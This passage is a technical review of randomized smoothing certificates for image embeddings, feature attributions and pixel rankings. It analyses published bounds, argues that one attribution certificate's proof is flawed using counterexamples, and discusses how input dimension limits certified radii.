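For the classification test, Xia and colleagues trained a small additional layer on the 50 ImageNet classes to convert the image embedding into a prediction vector of length 1. The system compares this vector with a learned prototype vector for each class. For retrieval, they used MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared the image embedding directly with the caption embeddings. The table shows the share of test images with a certified correct answer at σ = 0.5, using the denoiser and mapper.

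| Encoder | ImageNet class, ε = 0.25 | ImageNet class, ε = 0.5 | ImageNet class, ε = 1 | COCO caption, ε = 0.25 | COCO caption, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.0% | 72.6% | 50.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.6% | 81.3% | 64.0% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| EVA-CLIP | 76.3% | 71.3% | 57.3% | not reported | not reported |

The result for CLIP at a budget of 1 looks surprising, since hardly any of its image embeddings kept a bound above 0.5 at a budget of 0.75. Xia and colleagues explain that a class label can stay the same when the embedding moves far, if no other class is near. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a label can be certified through the image embedding only if the embedding has a positive bound, and at most 9.2% of CLIP's image embeddings can have one at a budget of 1. With σ = 0.5, a positive bound at that budget requires Φ⁻¹(S) above 2. In the test of image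 embeddings, only 9.2% of the photographs kept a bound above 0.5 at a budget of 0.625, which requires Φ⁻¹(S) above only 1.92.

The 50.0% makes sense only if it refers to the prediction vector of the added layer. This vector can be much more stable than the image embedding, because the layer may give nearly the same output for all images of a class. With a threshold of 0.71, a certificate at a budget of 1 would need prediction vectors with a mean cosine of about 0.998 under noise. Vectors this stable resemble the one-coordinate-per-class embedding from the previous section. The high certified accuracy therefore applies to the label, and another system that reads the same image embedding has only the weaker embedding guarantee.

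The cosine certificate adds little for class labels. At a budget of 1, an ordinary majority vote over the same noisy copies certified 53.0% for CLIP, 67.6% for SigLIP 2 and 54.5% for EVA-CLIP. Most of the benefit came from the added networks. For CLIP at that budget, the certified share rose from 6.6% without them to 29.8% with the mapper alone, 46.7% with the denoiser alone and 50.0% with both.

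Retrieval has no such layer. Captions in a large collection are often similar to each other, so the thresholds are high and a lower noise level can certify more answers. For CLIP, the average certified radius for the best caption was 0.068 at σ = 0.125, 0.100 at σ = 0.25 and only 0.035 at σ = 0.5. The average radii were only slightly larger, at 0.075, 0.113 and 0.040, when a correct caption just had to stay among the top five.

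The COCO percentages are low, but they still seem too high for thresholds near 1. At σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.5, the reported share for CLIP is 9.3%, while no ImageNet photograph kept even a bound of 0.5 with the same noise and budget. For both results to hold, COCO images would have to be much more stable under noise, or their thresholds much lower than in the example above. Xia and colleagues do not explain the difference. Until someone reproduces the COCO results, the ImageNet embedding table is stronger evidence of what the method guarantees for an image embedding.

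### Earlier ways to smooth a vector

Two earlier methods extended smoothing beyond class labels. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, look for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and return its centre, instead of averaging the outputs. Their method works for any kind of output with a suitable measure of distance, including images and the boxes that a face detector draws.

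The proof starts with a radius R such that the ball of radius R around the clean centre still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed attack. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the attacked input's noisy outputs therefore has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share an output, because one contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so their centres are at most 2R apart. For the clean ball to still contain more than half after any attack of size up to ε, the argument about a single direction requires it to hold enough of the clean image's noisy outputs before the attack. At the settings that Kumar and Goldstein use, this is about 87% if ε = σ and about 98% if ε = 2σ.

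Finding the exact centre can be very hard, so in practice one of the sampled outputs serves as the centre, which loosens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. Using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) loosens it further, to 10R. This is because the proof relies on the triangle inequality, by which a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, and cosine distance satisfies it only up to a factor of 2. Certifying a similarity of 0.5 at ε = σ would require about 87% of the noisy embeddings to have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the centre. Under the same conditions, measuring the angle instead would avoid the extra factor and certify a similarity of about 0.58.

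In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022), Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues average unit-length embeddings, as Xia and colleagues later did, but they bound how far the average can move. They prove that the average has a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, whatever the input and output dimensions. Along any single output direction, the average is a mean of numbers between −1 and 1, and moving the input by ε changes that mean by at most 0.8ε/σ. This bound also applies along the direction in which the average moves, so it limits the whole movement.

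Pautov and colleagues apply this to classifiers that learn a class from a few examples. Each class's prototype is the average embedding of its examples, and a new image gets the class of the nearest prototype. The certified radius is the distance from the smoothed embedding to the boundary between the two nearest prototypes, divided by the Lipschitz constant. Their formula for the distance to the boundary divides by the squared distance between the prototypes, but geometry requires dividing by the distance itself. As printed, the formula would overstate the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

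The Lipschitz constant also gives a cosine bound, through the displacement formula √(1 − a²/c²). In the worked example, suppose the noisy embeddings scatter evenly around the clean one, so that their average has the same direction and length 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the Lipschitz constant is about 1.6, so an attack of size 0.25 moves the average by at most 0.40. The cosine between the moved average and the clean embedding is then at least 0.90, while the formula of Xia and colleagues guarantees only 0.75. For an attack of size 0.5, the two bounds are nearly equal, with 0.46 from the Lipschitz constant and 0.48 from Xia and colleagues. Beyond 0.56 the Lipschitz bound is −1, while the bound of Xia and colleagues stays positive up to 0.82.

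So part of the weakness at small budgets comes from the proof, which replaces the length of the averaged vector by 1 and thereby treats every loss of length as a change of direction. As a result, the formula of Xia and colleagues certifies nothing for the caption decision with a threshold of 0.997, although the average still points in the same direction as the clean embedding and ranks the captions in the same order. But the average is 0.9 × 0.079 ≈ 0.071 from the boundary, and dividing by 1.6 gives a certified radius of about 0.045, a small budget that is enough to change a single pixel value by 11 steps.

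## How far does the guarantee for smoothed attributions reach, and is its proof sound?

Attributions, like embeddings, can be smoothed by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. Wang and Kong (2024) draw the noise uniformly from a ball instead of from a normal distribution. Their proof of a lower bound on the cosine similarity contains an error. With the error corrected, the bound excludes no possible value of the cosine similarity at any of the perturbation budgets in their main tables.

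### The formula

Let g(x) be the attribution of an image x, and let h(x) be the average of g over the ball of radius r around x. The theorem assumes only that the length of g never exceeds some number M. An attack of length ε shifts this ball by ε. Points in both the original and the shifted ball contribute equally to both averages, so the difference between the averages comes from the two crescents where the balls don't overlap.

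Let V_S be the volume of one ball and V_U the combined volume of the two crescents. The ratio V_U/V_S is 0 when the balls coincide and 2 when they no longer overlap. Since g is never longer than M, the average can move by at most a = M V_U/V_S. From this, Wang and Kong derive

cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≥ ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²(V_U/V_S)²)

for budgets up to 2r. Suppose the balls share 60% of their volume and ‖h(x)‖ is 0.8M. Each crescent is then 40% of a ball, so V_U/V_S is 0.8 and the average can move by 0.8M, its own length. The formula gives 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

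Wang and Kong applied the guarantee to integrated gradients, using 100,000 sampled points per image. Two of their MNIST networks were trained to resist attribution attacks. IG-NORM penalises changes in the integrated gradients, and IGR penalises a fall in their cosine similarity. The table lists some of the bounds.

| Images and network | ε = 0.5, r = 2 | ε = 0.5, r = 3.5 | ε = 1, r = 2 | ε = 1, r = 3.5 |
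|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.373 | 0.506 | 0.326 | 0.418 |
| MNIST, IG-NORM | 0.473 | 0.591 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| MNIST, IGR | 0.479 | 0.639 | 0.456 | 0.536 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.175 | 0.250 |

Across all radii and budgets, the bounds ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. To check the MNIST bounds, Wang and Kong attacked every image 20 times, which gave 200,000 attacked images for each combination of radius and budget. None of these images had a similarity below the bound.

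### Shifted balls hardly overlap in high dimensions

The plane halfway between the two centres cuts the shared region into two equal caps. A point of the original ball lies in a cap of this size if its coordinate along the attack direction exceeds ε/2. For a random point in a ball of radius r, this coordinate is close to normal with standard deviation r/√d, where d is the input dimension. The share of a ball's volume that lies in the overlap is therefore about

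2(1 − Φ(ε√d / (2r)))

The table gives this share for a radius of 3.5, the largest in Wang and Kong's experiments.

| Input dimension d | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (discs in a plane) | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 69% | 4.5% | 0.006% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 43% | 0.007% | below 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 3 in 100 million | below 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ | below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ |

Two balls in 150,528 dimensions share almost no volume when one is shifted from the other by a seventh of their radius, although two discs shifted by the same fraction share most of their area. This is because nearly all points of such a high-dimensional ball have a coordinate close to 0 along any given direction. Noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 3.5 in this space changes each pixel value with a standard deviation of only 0.009, or about 2 steps of 1/255, so its effect is roughly that of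 Gaussian noise with σ = 0.009. Cohen and colleagues used σ between 0.25 and 1 on images of this size. Matching σ = 0.5 would take a ball of radius 194.

Once the overlap is gone, V_U/V_S stays at 2 and the formula becomes ‖h(x)‖/√(‖h(x)‖² + 4M²), which does not depend on the budget. Since h(x) is an average of vectors of length at most M, its own length is at most M, and the value is at most 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

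This conflicts with Wang and Kong's remark that the similarity tends to 0 as the budget grows and that the bound then becomes trivial. Their formula does not tend to 0 unless ‖h(x)‖ is tiny compared with M. It also conflicts with the ceiling on every certificate. If the budget is large enough to reach an image whose smoothed attribution is perpendicular to that of the original, a valid bound cannot be above 0.

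The ImageNet results show a further inconsistency. With r = 3.5, the formula should give the same value for an image at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2, to more than a hundred decimal places, but the reported bounds fall from 0.30 to 0.25 to 0.20. Wang and Kong put the sampling error on ImageNet at about 0.001, which is too small to explain the fall. They may have used different images for each budget, but the formula cannot have produced the decline.

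### Where the proof goes wrong

The bound on how far the average can move is correct. The error comes in the next step, which looks for the direction of movement that lowers the cosine most. Wang and Kong write the cosine as a function of the angle θ between h(x) and the displacement, and the derivative that they print is correct. For a fixed displacement length a, it is proportional to

a² sin θ × (a + ‖h(x)‖ cos θ)

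Setting the bracket to zero gives cos θ = −a/‖h(x)‖, the slightly backward displacement derived earlier for any vector. The proof instead places the minimum at a right angle, cos θ = 0. The correct lowest cosine is √(1 − a²/‖h(x)‖²) when a is smaller than ‖h(x)‖, and −1 when a is larger.

In the example with 60% overlap, a equals ‖h(x)‖ and the formula gives 0.71. But an attack could cancel the averaged attribution completely at that point, and any slightly larger budget could reverse it.

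A value T from the published formula corresponds to a/‖h(x)‖ = √(1/T² − 1), so it is easy to correct.

| Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 |
| below 0.707 | −1 |

The correction changes bounds near 1 only slightly, but it reduces any bound below 0.707 to −1. The highest value in the two main tables is 0.639, so every bound in them becomes −1, which is trivial in the strict sense because cosine similarity can't be lower.

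### Counterexamples

A theorem can be true even if its proof contains a wrong step, so showing that the formula is false requires a counterexample. Let u be a unit vector, and suppose the attribution is Mu inside the original ball and −Mu outside it. The theorem allows this because the attribution's length is always M. The average over the original ball is Mu. An attack of length 2r moves the ball completely outside the original one, so the new average is −Mu. The cosine between the two averages is −1, but the formula gives 0.447.

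A very simple model behaves almost like the seemingly contrived attribution that changes sign at the surface of a ball around one particular image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies stability with the one-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), where w is a fixed vector and H is a smooth function of one number. The model's simplest attribution is its gradient, H′(w · x) times w. This gradient can only point in the direction of w or the opposite direction, so the cosine between two gradients is either 1 or −1. The published formula rests on the case of a perpendicular displacement, which cannot occur in this model.

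Let H rise with a constant slope up to a peak and then fall with the same slope. Place the clean image ε/2 before the peak, and let the attack move it to ε/2 beyond the peak. By symmetry, the averaged gradient after the attack is exactly opposite to the one before, so the cosine is −1. If s is the share of each ball in the overlap, the clean average has length M(1 − s), and V_U/V_S is 2(1 − s). The allowed displacement is therefore exactly twice the length of the average, and the formula gives 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 for every budget, radius and dimension. (Rounding off the peak slightly makes H smooth and hardly changes the averages.)

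The theorem fails even if only absolute values are compared. This matters because Wang and Kong say at one point that they consider only cosines between 0 and 1. Suppose an attribution has no negative scores and puts a score of M on one pixel inside the original ball and on a different pixel outside it. After an attack, the cosine between the averages is s/√(s² + (1 − s)²), which is lower than the value from the published formula whenever s is below one half. When the balls no longer overlap, the true cosine is 0, but the formula still gives 0.447. The absolute values of unrelated attributions can also easily have a similarity of 0.64 or more, so most of the published bounds would be trivial in the weaker sense even if they were valid.

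For signed attributions, an overlap of one half is also the limit for any proof that uses only M and the clean average. A counterexample is a g that equals h(x) throughout the original ball and −M times the direction of h(x) outside it. Once the shifted ball shares less than half its volume with the original, the average of g over the shifted ball points opposite to h(x). The overlap falls to one half at a budget of about 1.35 r/√d. With r = 3.5, that is 0.17 for MNIST and 0.012 for ImageNet, where an attacker could change one pixel value by 3 steps. Both are below 0.5, the smallest budget in the main tables.

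### Values too high for the formula itself

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent with the formula even without the correction. Because h(x) can be no longer than M, the formula has a maximum value for each radius and budget. On MNIST with ε = 0.5 and r = 3.5, where the overlap is 4.5%, V_U/V_S is 1.91 and the formula can give at most 0.464. The reported values for all three networks are higher, up to 0.639. In the whole MNIST table, 17 of the 39 bounds exceed their maximum.

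Wang and Kong also turn the formula round to compute the largest budget at which the similarity stays above a chosen threshold. For MNIST with r = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9, they list budgets of about 0.039. The steps for repeating this calculation are short:

1. A bound of 0.9 requires a/‖h(x)‖ to be at most √(1/0.81 − 1) ≈ 0.484.
2. Since ‖h(x)‖ is at most M, V_U/V_S can be at most 0.484, so the balls must share at least 1 − 0.484/2 ≈ 75.8% of their volume.
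3. The overlap is 75.8% when ε√d/(2r) ≈ 0.308. With √d = 28 and r = 0.5, this gives ε ≈ 0.011.

The listed budget is three and a half times as large. At 0.039, the uncorrected formula could guarantee a similarity of at most 0.57. The stated result also omits a square root that appears in its proof, but leaving it out would reduce the allowance further, to about 0.005.

The same calculation applies to the smallest ball that reaches a threshold of 0.9 on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5. Wang and Kong list a radius of 75, which they call extremely large, but the formula requires at least 315, twice the typical distance between two images of random pixels. Noise from a ball of radius 315 has a standard deviation of about 0.8 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so little of the photograph would remain visible.

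The most likely cause is that M is too small, though this is an inference. Wang and Kong explain that integrated gradients are bounded because the scores add up to the change in the model's output. But the sum limits the length of the vector only if no score is negative. Scores of 3 and −2.5 add up to 0.5, but the vector (3, −2.5) has length 3.9. If the calculation took M from the model's output, h(x) could be longer than M.

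No correction to the theorem seems to have appeared. Later work on certified explanations cites it without noting an error.

### Why 200,000 attacks did not expose the error

The counterexamples show that an attribution function could break the bound, but no attack on the real networks tested on MNIST did. The published formula is exactly correct when an attack moves the averaged attribution at a right angle to itself, even if the displacement is the longest that the theorem allows. In high dimensions, a displacement is usually close to perpendicular unless someone has aimed it backwards. The displacements in the MNIST attacks were probably close to perpendicular and also much shorter than the maximum, which would explain why the bound held. This is a guess, because Wang and Kong do not report the angles.

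The attack tried to push the most important pixels out of the top 100, and Wang and Kong then measured the resulting cosine. An attack that targeted the cosine directly might have reduced it more. But at the budgets listed for a threshold of 0.8, with r = 1, they report similarities of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.88 for the three MNIST networks, which leaves little room for a better attack.

On CIFAR-10, the paper compares the bound with the measured similarity for the 200 images, out of 10,000, where the gap was smallest. It presents the small positive gaps as evidence that the bound is valid and tight. But these images were chosen for their small gaps, so they are little evidence of how tight the bound is for the rest. The gaps are also weak evidence of validity, because the attack had a different aim.

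Experiments that do not depend on the theorem showed that smoothing can make attributions harder to change. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a ball of radius 0.5, smoothed attributions kept more of their top pixels and more of their ranking under attack than ordinary ones. For robustly trained networks, smoothing made little difference and sometimes did not help.

### What a corrected certificate would need

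The sound part of the proof still gives a certificate. If the largest possible displacement a is below ‖h(x)‖, the cosine similarity is at least √(1 − a²/‖h(x)‖²). For small budgets ε, a is about 0.8Mε√d/r. This is the bound of Pautov and colleagues for Gaussian smoothing, with r/√d in place of σ and vectors of length up to M instead of 1.

A much larger ball would therefore extend the guarantee. With r = 194, the overlap on ImageNet stays above one half up to a budget of 0.67, compared with 0.012 for r = 3.5. But heavy noise also makes the attributions of the noisy copies differ more, which shortens their average, and a displacement of the same length can then turn that average further. If the average shrinks to half of M, the corrected bound is −1 as soon as the two balls share less than 75% of their volume, which for r = 194 happens at a budget of 0.32. Whether such a certificate is useful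 on ImageNet therefore depends on the length of the averaged attribution under heavy noise, which Wang and Kong's tables do not include. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey of attribution methods, lists tight bounds on how far an attribution can change as an open problem and describes the existing certificates from randomized smoothing as a partial answer.

### Center Smoothing on attributions

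Wang and Kong compared their method with Kumar and Goldstein's Center Smoothing, which certifies a limit on how far the centre of a ball of noisy outputs can move. They applied Center Smoothing to gradient attributions of the IG-NORM network on MNIST. It gives an upper bound on 1 minus the cosine, shown in the table as a lower bound on the cosine.

| ℓ2 budget | Upper limit on 1 − cosine | Lower bound on cosine |
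|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.207 | −0.21 |
| 0.2 | 1.729 | −0.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.843 | −0.84 |
| 0.4 | 1.907 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | −1.00 |

They conclude that Center Smoothing is too loose for this task, and the numbers support that conclusion. Even at the smallest budget, its bound is below 0, the baseline for random signed vectors. Part of the looseness comes from the extra factor it needs for cosine distance. Their own bounds of 0.40 to 0.59 for the same network at a budget of 0.5 are no longer good evidence that their method does far better, because its correct value would be −1 there too.

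### Certifying which pixels matter most

Other certificates apply to the ranking of pixels instead of the cosine. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, trace this approach to Levine and colleagues (2019), who proved a lower limit on how many of the k most important pixels stay the same under attack. Levine and colleagues kept only the largest scores in the gradient attribution for each noisy copy of an image, then averaged the results. Liu and colleagues (2022) extended the limit to other norms and tightened it with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result.

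Reducing the scores to values between 0 and 1 lets us apply the lemma about smoothed scores from the previous section. Suppose the attribution method marks pixel A as important in 90% of the noisy copies and pixel B in 20%. An attack of size ε can lower A's share no further than Φ(1.28 − ε/σ) and raise B's no further than Φ(−0.84 + ε/σ). These limits meet at ε = 1.06σ, so A is certain to stay ahead of B under any smaller attack. The argument applies to each pair of pixels separately and does not depend on the length of any vector.

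The overlap between two top-k lists has its own chance baseline. Two random sets of 20% of the pixels share about 20% of their members, so a guarantee that 20% of the top pixels stay in the list would be trivial in the weaker sense.

Anani and colleagues object that any guarantee for a whole image is a single number, which a small group of unstable pixels can drag down and which does not tell the user where the stable pixels are. Their own method certifies each pixel separately:

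1. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 to the image 100 times and compute the attribution of each noisy copy.
2. In each attribution, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel as important if it is in the top group in more than 75% of noisy copies, with allowance for sampling error at 99.9% confidence. Certify it as unimportant if it is in the bottom group that often. Otherwise, leave it uncertified.

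The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10, a fifth of the smallest budget in Wang and Kong's main tables. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by about 26 steps on the 0–255 scale, or all 150,528 values by less than a tenth of a step each.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. Integrated gradients, the method that Wang and Kong certified, did very badly. It had almost no certified pixels when computed for the input pixels of a ResNet-18 network. An uncertified pixel is only one for which the proof fails, so this does not prove that an attack could change its attribution. However, the method's rankings do vary a great deal under moderate noise.

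Two methods did much better at the input. RISE had the highest certified share. It covers random parts of the image, records the effect on the model's score, and averages over 6,000 masks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's score back through the network one layer at a time, came second. The certified share fell for most methods when Anani and colleagues raised the radius to 0.17 and 0.22, because a larger radius requires more noise.

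A high certified share does not make an explanation useful. Plain gradients had some of the highest shares when Anani and colleagues computed them at the network's last spatial layer instead of at the input, but these attributions were nearly constant grid patterns that hardly depended on the image. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has a perfect cosine guarantee for the same reason. To detect this, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct photograph. The gradients at the last layer scored no better than chance. RISE, LRP and a method that slides a patch over the image were close to perfect when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important. Removing the certified pixels of RISE or LRP also lowered the model's confidence faster than removing those of other methods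 at the input, so those pixels mattered to the prediction.

Certified shares are better evidence of a stable explanation when K is large or when they cover the important pixels alone. If an attribution were pure noise and K were 5%, each pixel would land in the bottom group in about 95% of the noisy copies. With enough copies, the method would certify nearly every pixel as unimportant, and the certified share would be close to 100%. If K were 50%, each pixel would fall in either group half the time, and almost none would pass the 75% threshold.

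The number of copies also limits how high the threshold can be. When Anani and colleagues raised it from 75% to 95%, every method's certified share fell to zero. Even if all 100 copies agree about a pixel, the lower confidence limit on the true rate of agreement is 93.3%, so no pixel could have passed. Using more copies would solve this but would take more computation.

### Weaker kinds of guarantee

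Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that existing certificates need heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. Their "soft stability" guarantee is probabilistic, so it need not hold for every allowed change. They can estimate it for any attribution method from a modest number of samples, and they find that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing of earlier methods. However, even a high probability leaves out rare changes, and an attacker would look for those.

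*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) combines smoothing with conformal methods, which use a sample of inputs to set a limit that holds for a stated share of new inputs of the same kind. Smoothing the explanation limits how fast it can change, even when the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. The conformal step then sets a limit on the instability that actually occurs, which can be much tighter than the limit from a worst-case proof. This limit relies on new inputs resembling the sample, and an attacker has good reason to choose one that does not.

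## Does the number of input dimensions itself limit what can be certified?

The valid smoothing certificates for labels, embeddings and pixel rankings all stop at ℓ2 budgets of a few times σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. The whole noise vector is much longer, with a length close to σ√d for Gaussian noise in d dimensions. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, therefore picture the noisy copies of an image as spread evenly over a sphere of that radius around it. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so a certified radius of 4σ is about 1% of the sphere's radius. For an MNIST digit, with 784 input dimensions, it is 14%.

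Moving a sphere by 1% of its radius can carry most of its points across a flat boundary, because nearly every point has a coordinate of only about σ along the attack direction. If the boundary is 2σ from the image, 98% of the noisy copies start on the image's side. After a shift of 4σ toward the boundary, 98% of them are on the other side.

Shrinking the noise afterwards does not by itself increase the certified radius. Saremi and Srivastava pass each noisy copy through a denoiser before classifying it. If the clean data follow a normal distribution around the origin with standard deviation σ₀ per coordinate, the best estimate of the clean image is the noisy copy multiplied by 1/(1 + σ²/σ₀²). With σ = σ₀, this halves both the radius of the sphere and the distance from its centre to any flat boundary through the origin, so the certified radius stays the same. Real boundaries are more complicated,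 and a denoiser can help with them by making the classifier more consistent. On MNIST, a denoiser combined with training on attacks gave a certified accuracy of at least 95% at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 81% at 1.5.

### The cap from finite sampling

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence limit on the winning label's true share. *RRISE* (2026) explains that this is usually the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is exact for shares estimated by counting.

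The highest possible limit comes from a run in which all n copies get the same label. If the true share were p, the chance of such a run would be pⁿ. The lower limit at confidence 1 − α is the value of p for which this chance equals α:

p = α^(1/n) ≈ 1 − ln(1/α)/n

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, p is 0.999931 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81, so no image can have a certified radius above 3.81σ, however stable its label is. A million copies raise the limit to 4.35σ and a billion to 5.68σ. A radius of 10σ would require about 10²⁴ copies.

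The cap does not depend on the input dimension. Sampling takes a lot of computation, though, and *RRISE* (2026) aims to avoid repeating it for every image. It trains a second network to predict the class shares, then calibrates the predictions once so that the resulting radii hold with a stated high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also looks for certificates that need less computation, and notes that the standard certificate depends on the classifier only through p. Estimating p with less computation does not change the formula that turns p into a radius.

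### What an ℓ∞ budget costs

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change all d pixel values by ε, which gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d. The table converts two common ℓ∞ budgets to ℓ2 lengths and gives the smallest σ that could cover them with 100,000 copies, assuming every copy gets the same label.

| Image | Input dimension | ℓ2 length at 8/255 | Smallest σ | ℓ2 length at 16/255 | Smallest σ |
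|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 3.48 | 0.91 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 24.3 | 6.4 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 3.2 would swamp a photograph. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had already dropped to 44% accuracy at σ = 1.

Cosine certificates lose just as much when an ℓ2 budget is converted to a per-pixel limit. The most stable image in the earlier worked example, with a mean cosine of 0.99 under noise of σ = 0.5, had a positive bound up to an ℓ2 budget of 1.29. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, that budget allows each value to change by only 0.85 of a 1/255 step. If an attacker may change every value by one full step, the bound is −1.

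### What the theorems rule out

The factor √d might be a peculiarity of Gaussian noise. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise whose coordinates are independent draws from one distribution. They worked with ℓp norms, which raise the size of each coordinate to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. The ℓ2 norm is the case p = 2, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. For a very broad class of such noise and any p above 2, they proved that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as

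1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

Going from CIFAR-10 to 224 × 224 images multiplies the dimension by 49, which divides the limit by 7 in the ℓ∞ norm and by about 2.6 in the ℓ4 norm. In the ℓ2 norm the exponent is 0, so the formula gives no decline. Multiplying the noise by ten multiplies every certified radius by ten, so these comparisons assume the same amount of noise per pixel value.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, dropped the assumption of independent coordinates. Their theorem allows any noise distribution, even a different one for every input, but requires two things of it:

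- **Robustness.** If a class has a share of at least 1/2 + s at an input, it must keep at least half the votes after any change smaller than ε, whatever the base classifier is.
- **Accuracy.** If two inputs are at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier must give shares that differ by at least ℓ after smoothing.

When s is small enough relative to ℓ, the radius ε can be at most of order 1/√d in the ℓ∞ norm and at most a constant in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. Gaussian noise achieves radii of these orders, so other noise could improve the radius only by a constant factor.

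The accuracy condition explains the √d. Changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 has ℓ∞ size 1, so it has to be detectable in the noisy image. Changing all d values by 1 has the same ℓ∞ size, but the effects of the individual changes add up. With Gaussian noise, the first change moves the cloud of noisy copies a distance of 1, and the second moves it a distance of √d. An attacker can therefore make each individual change about √d times smaller and still have a noticeable total effect. Yang and colleagues prove that no choice of noise can prevent this accumulation.

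For ℓ2 attacks, the theorem limits the certified radius to a constant multiple of the distance at which inputs must remain distinguishable. If the noise only has to preserve the difference between photographs at an ℓ2 distance of 18, the limit is a multiple of 18. The theorem therefore allows the certified radius to grow with image size if the distances between relevant images grow too.

Yang and colleagues also tested different shapes of noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with spherical symmetry certified more images against ℓ∞ attacks than cubical noise did, even though an ℓ∞ budget allows a cube of changes around the image. Cubical noise was best against ℓ1 attacks, which have a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. Against ℓ2 attacks, none of their alternatives beat the Gaussian.

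Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, approached the problem from the size of the noise. They assume a guarantee for every possible base classifier against ℓp changes with p above 2. If δ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes, the average squared noise in 99% of the pixel values must be at least of order

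d^(1 − 2/p) ε² (1 − δ)/δ²

For ℓ∞ attacks, the typical noise added to each pixel value must therefore grow in proportion to ε√d. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information in the image. Yang and colleagues consider this indirect evidence, because proving that the noise must be large does not rule out a classifier that can classify accurately despite it.

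Jamie Hayes (2020) studied certificates that use statistical divergences to measure how far an attack shifts the noise distribution, and also found that the certifiable radius vanishes as p increases. All four results concern certificates that must hold for any base classifier with the observed class shares. None of them shows that a particular network changes its answer just beyond its certified radius.

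### Does the ℓ2 radius shrink as well?

A 2021 result often appears in summaries as proof that even the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture*, considered continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin, so that every noise vector is as likely as its opposite. Let Ψ⁻¹(p) be the length that a share p of the noise vectors stays below. Apart from a tiny correction to p, their bound is

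certified ℓ2 radius < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(p)

The factor 5/√d falls as d grows, but the length Ψ⁻¹(p) can rise enough to offset this. For Gaussian noise, this length is close to σ√d, so the square roots cancel and the bound is about 5σ. At p = 0.999, the bound is about 5.4σ for an MNIST digit, 5.2σ for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 5.0σ for a 224 × 224 photograph. The standard formula gives 3.09σ in all three cases.

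The bound shrinks as 1/√d only if σ is reduced as the image grows, so that the total length of the noise stays fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) plots the bound with σ = 1/√d, which produces the decline in its graph. With σ fixed, the graph would be almost flat.

Wu and colleagues extend the mismatch of scales from Gaussian noise to other symmetric noise. For any such noise, the certified radius is at most about 5/√d times the length of the noise, or 1.3% of it for 224 × 224 photographs. The bound also applies to Wang and Kong's noise, which is drawn uniformly from balls symmetric about the origin. With their ball of radius 3.5, a guarantee based only on class shares cannot extend beyond about 0.045.

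### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

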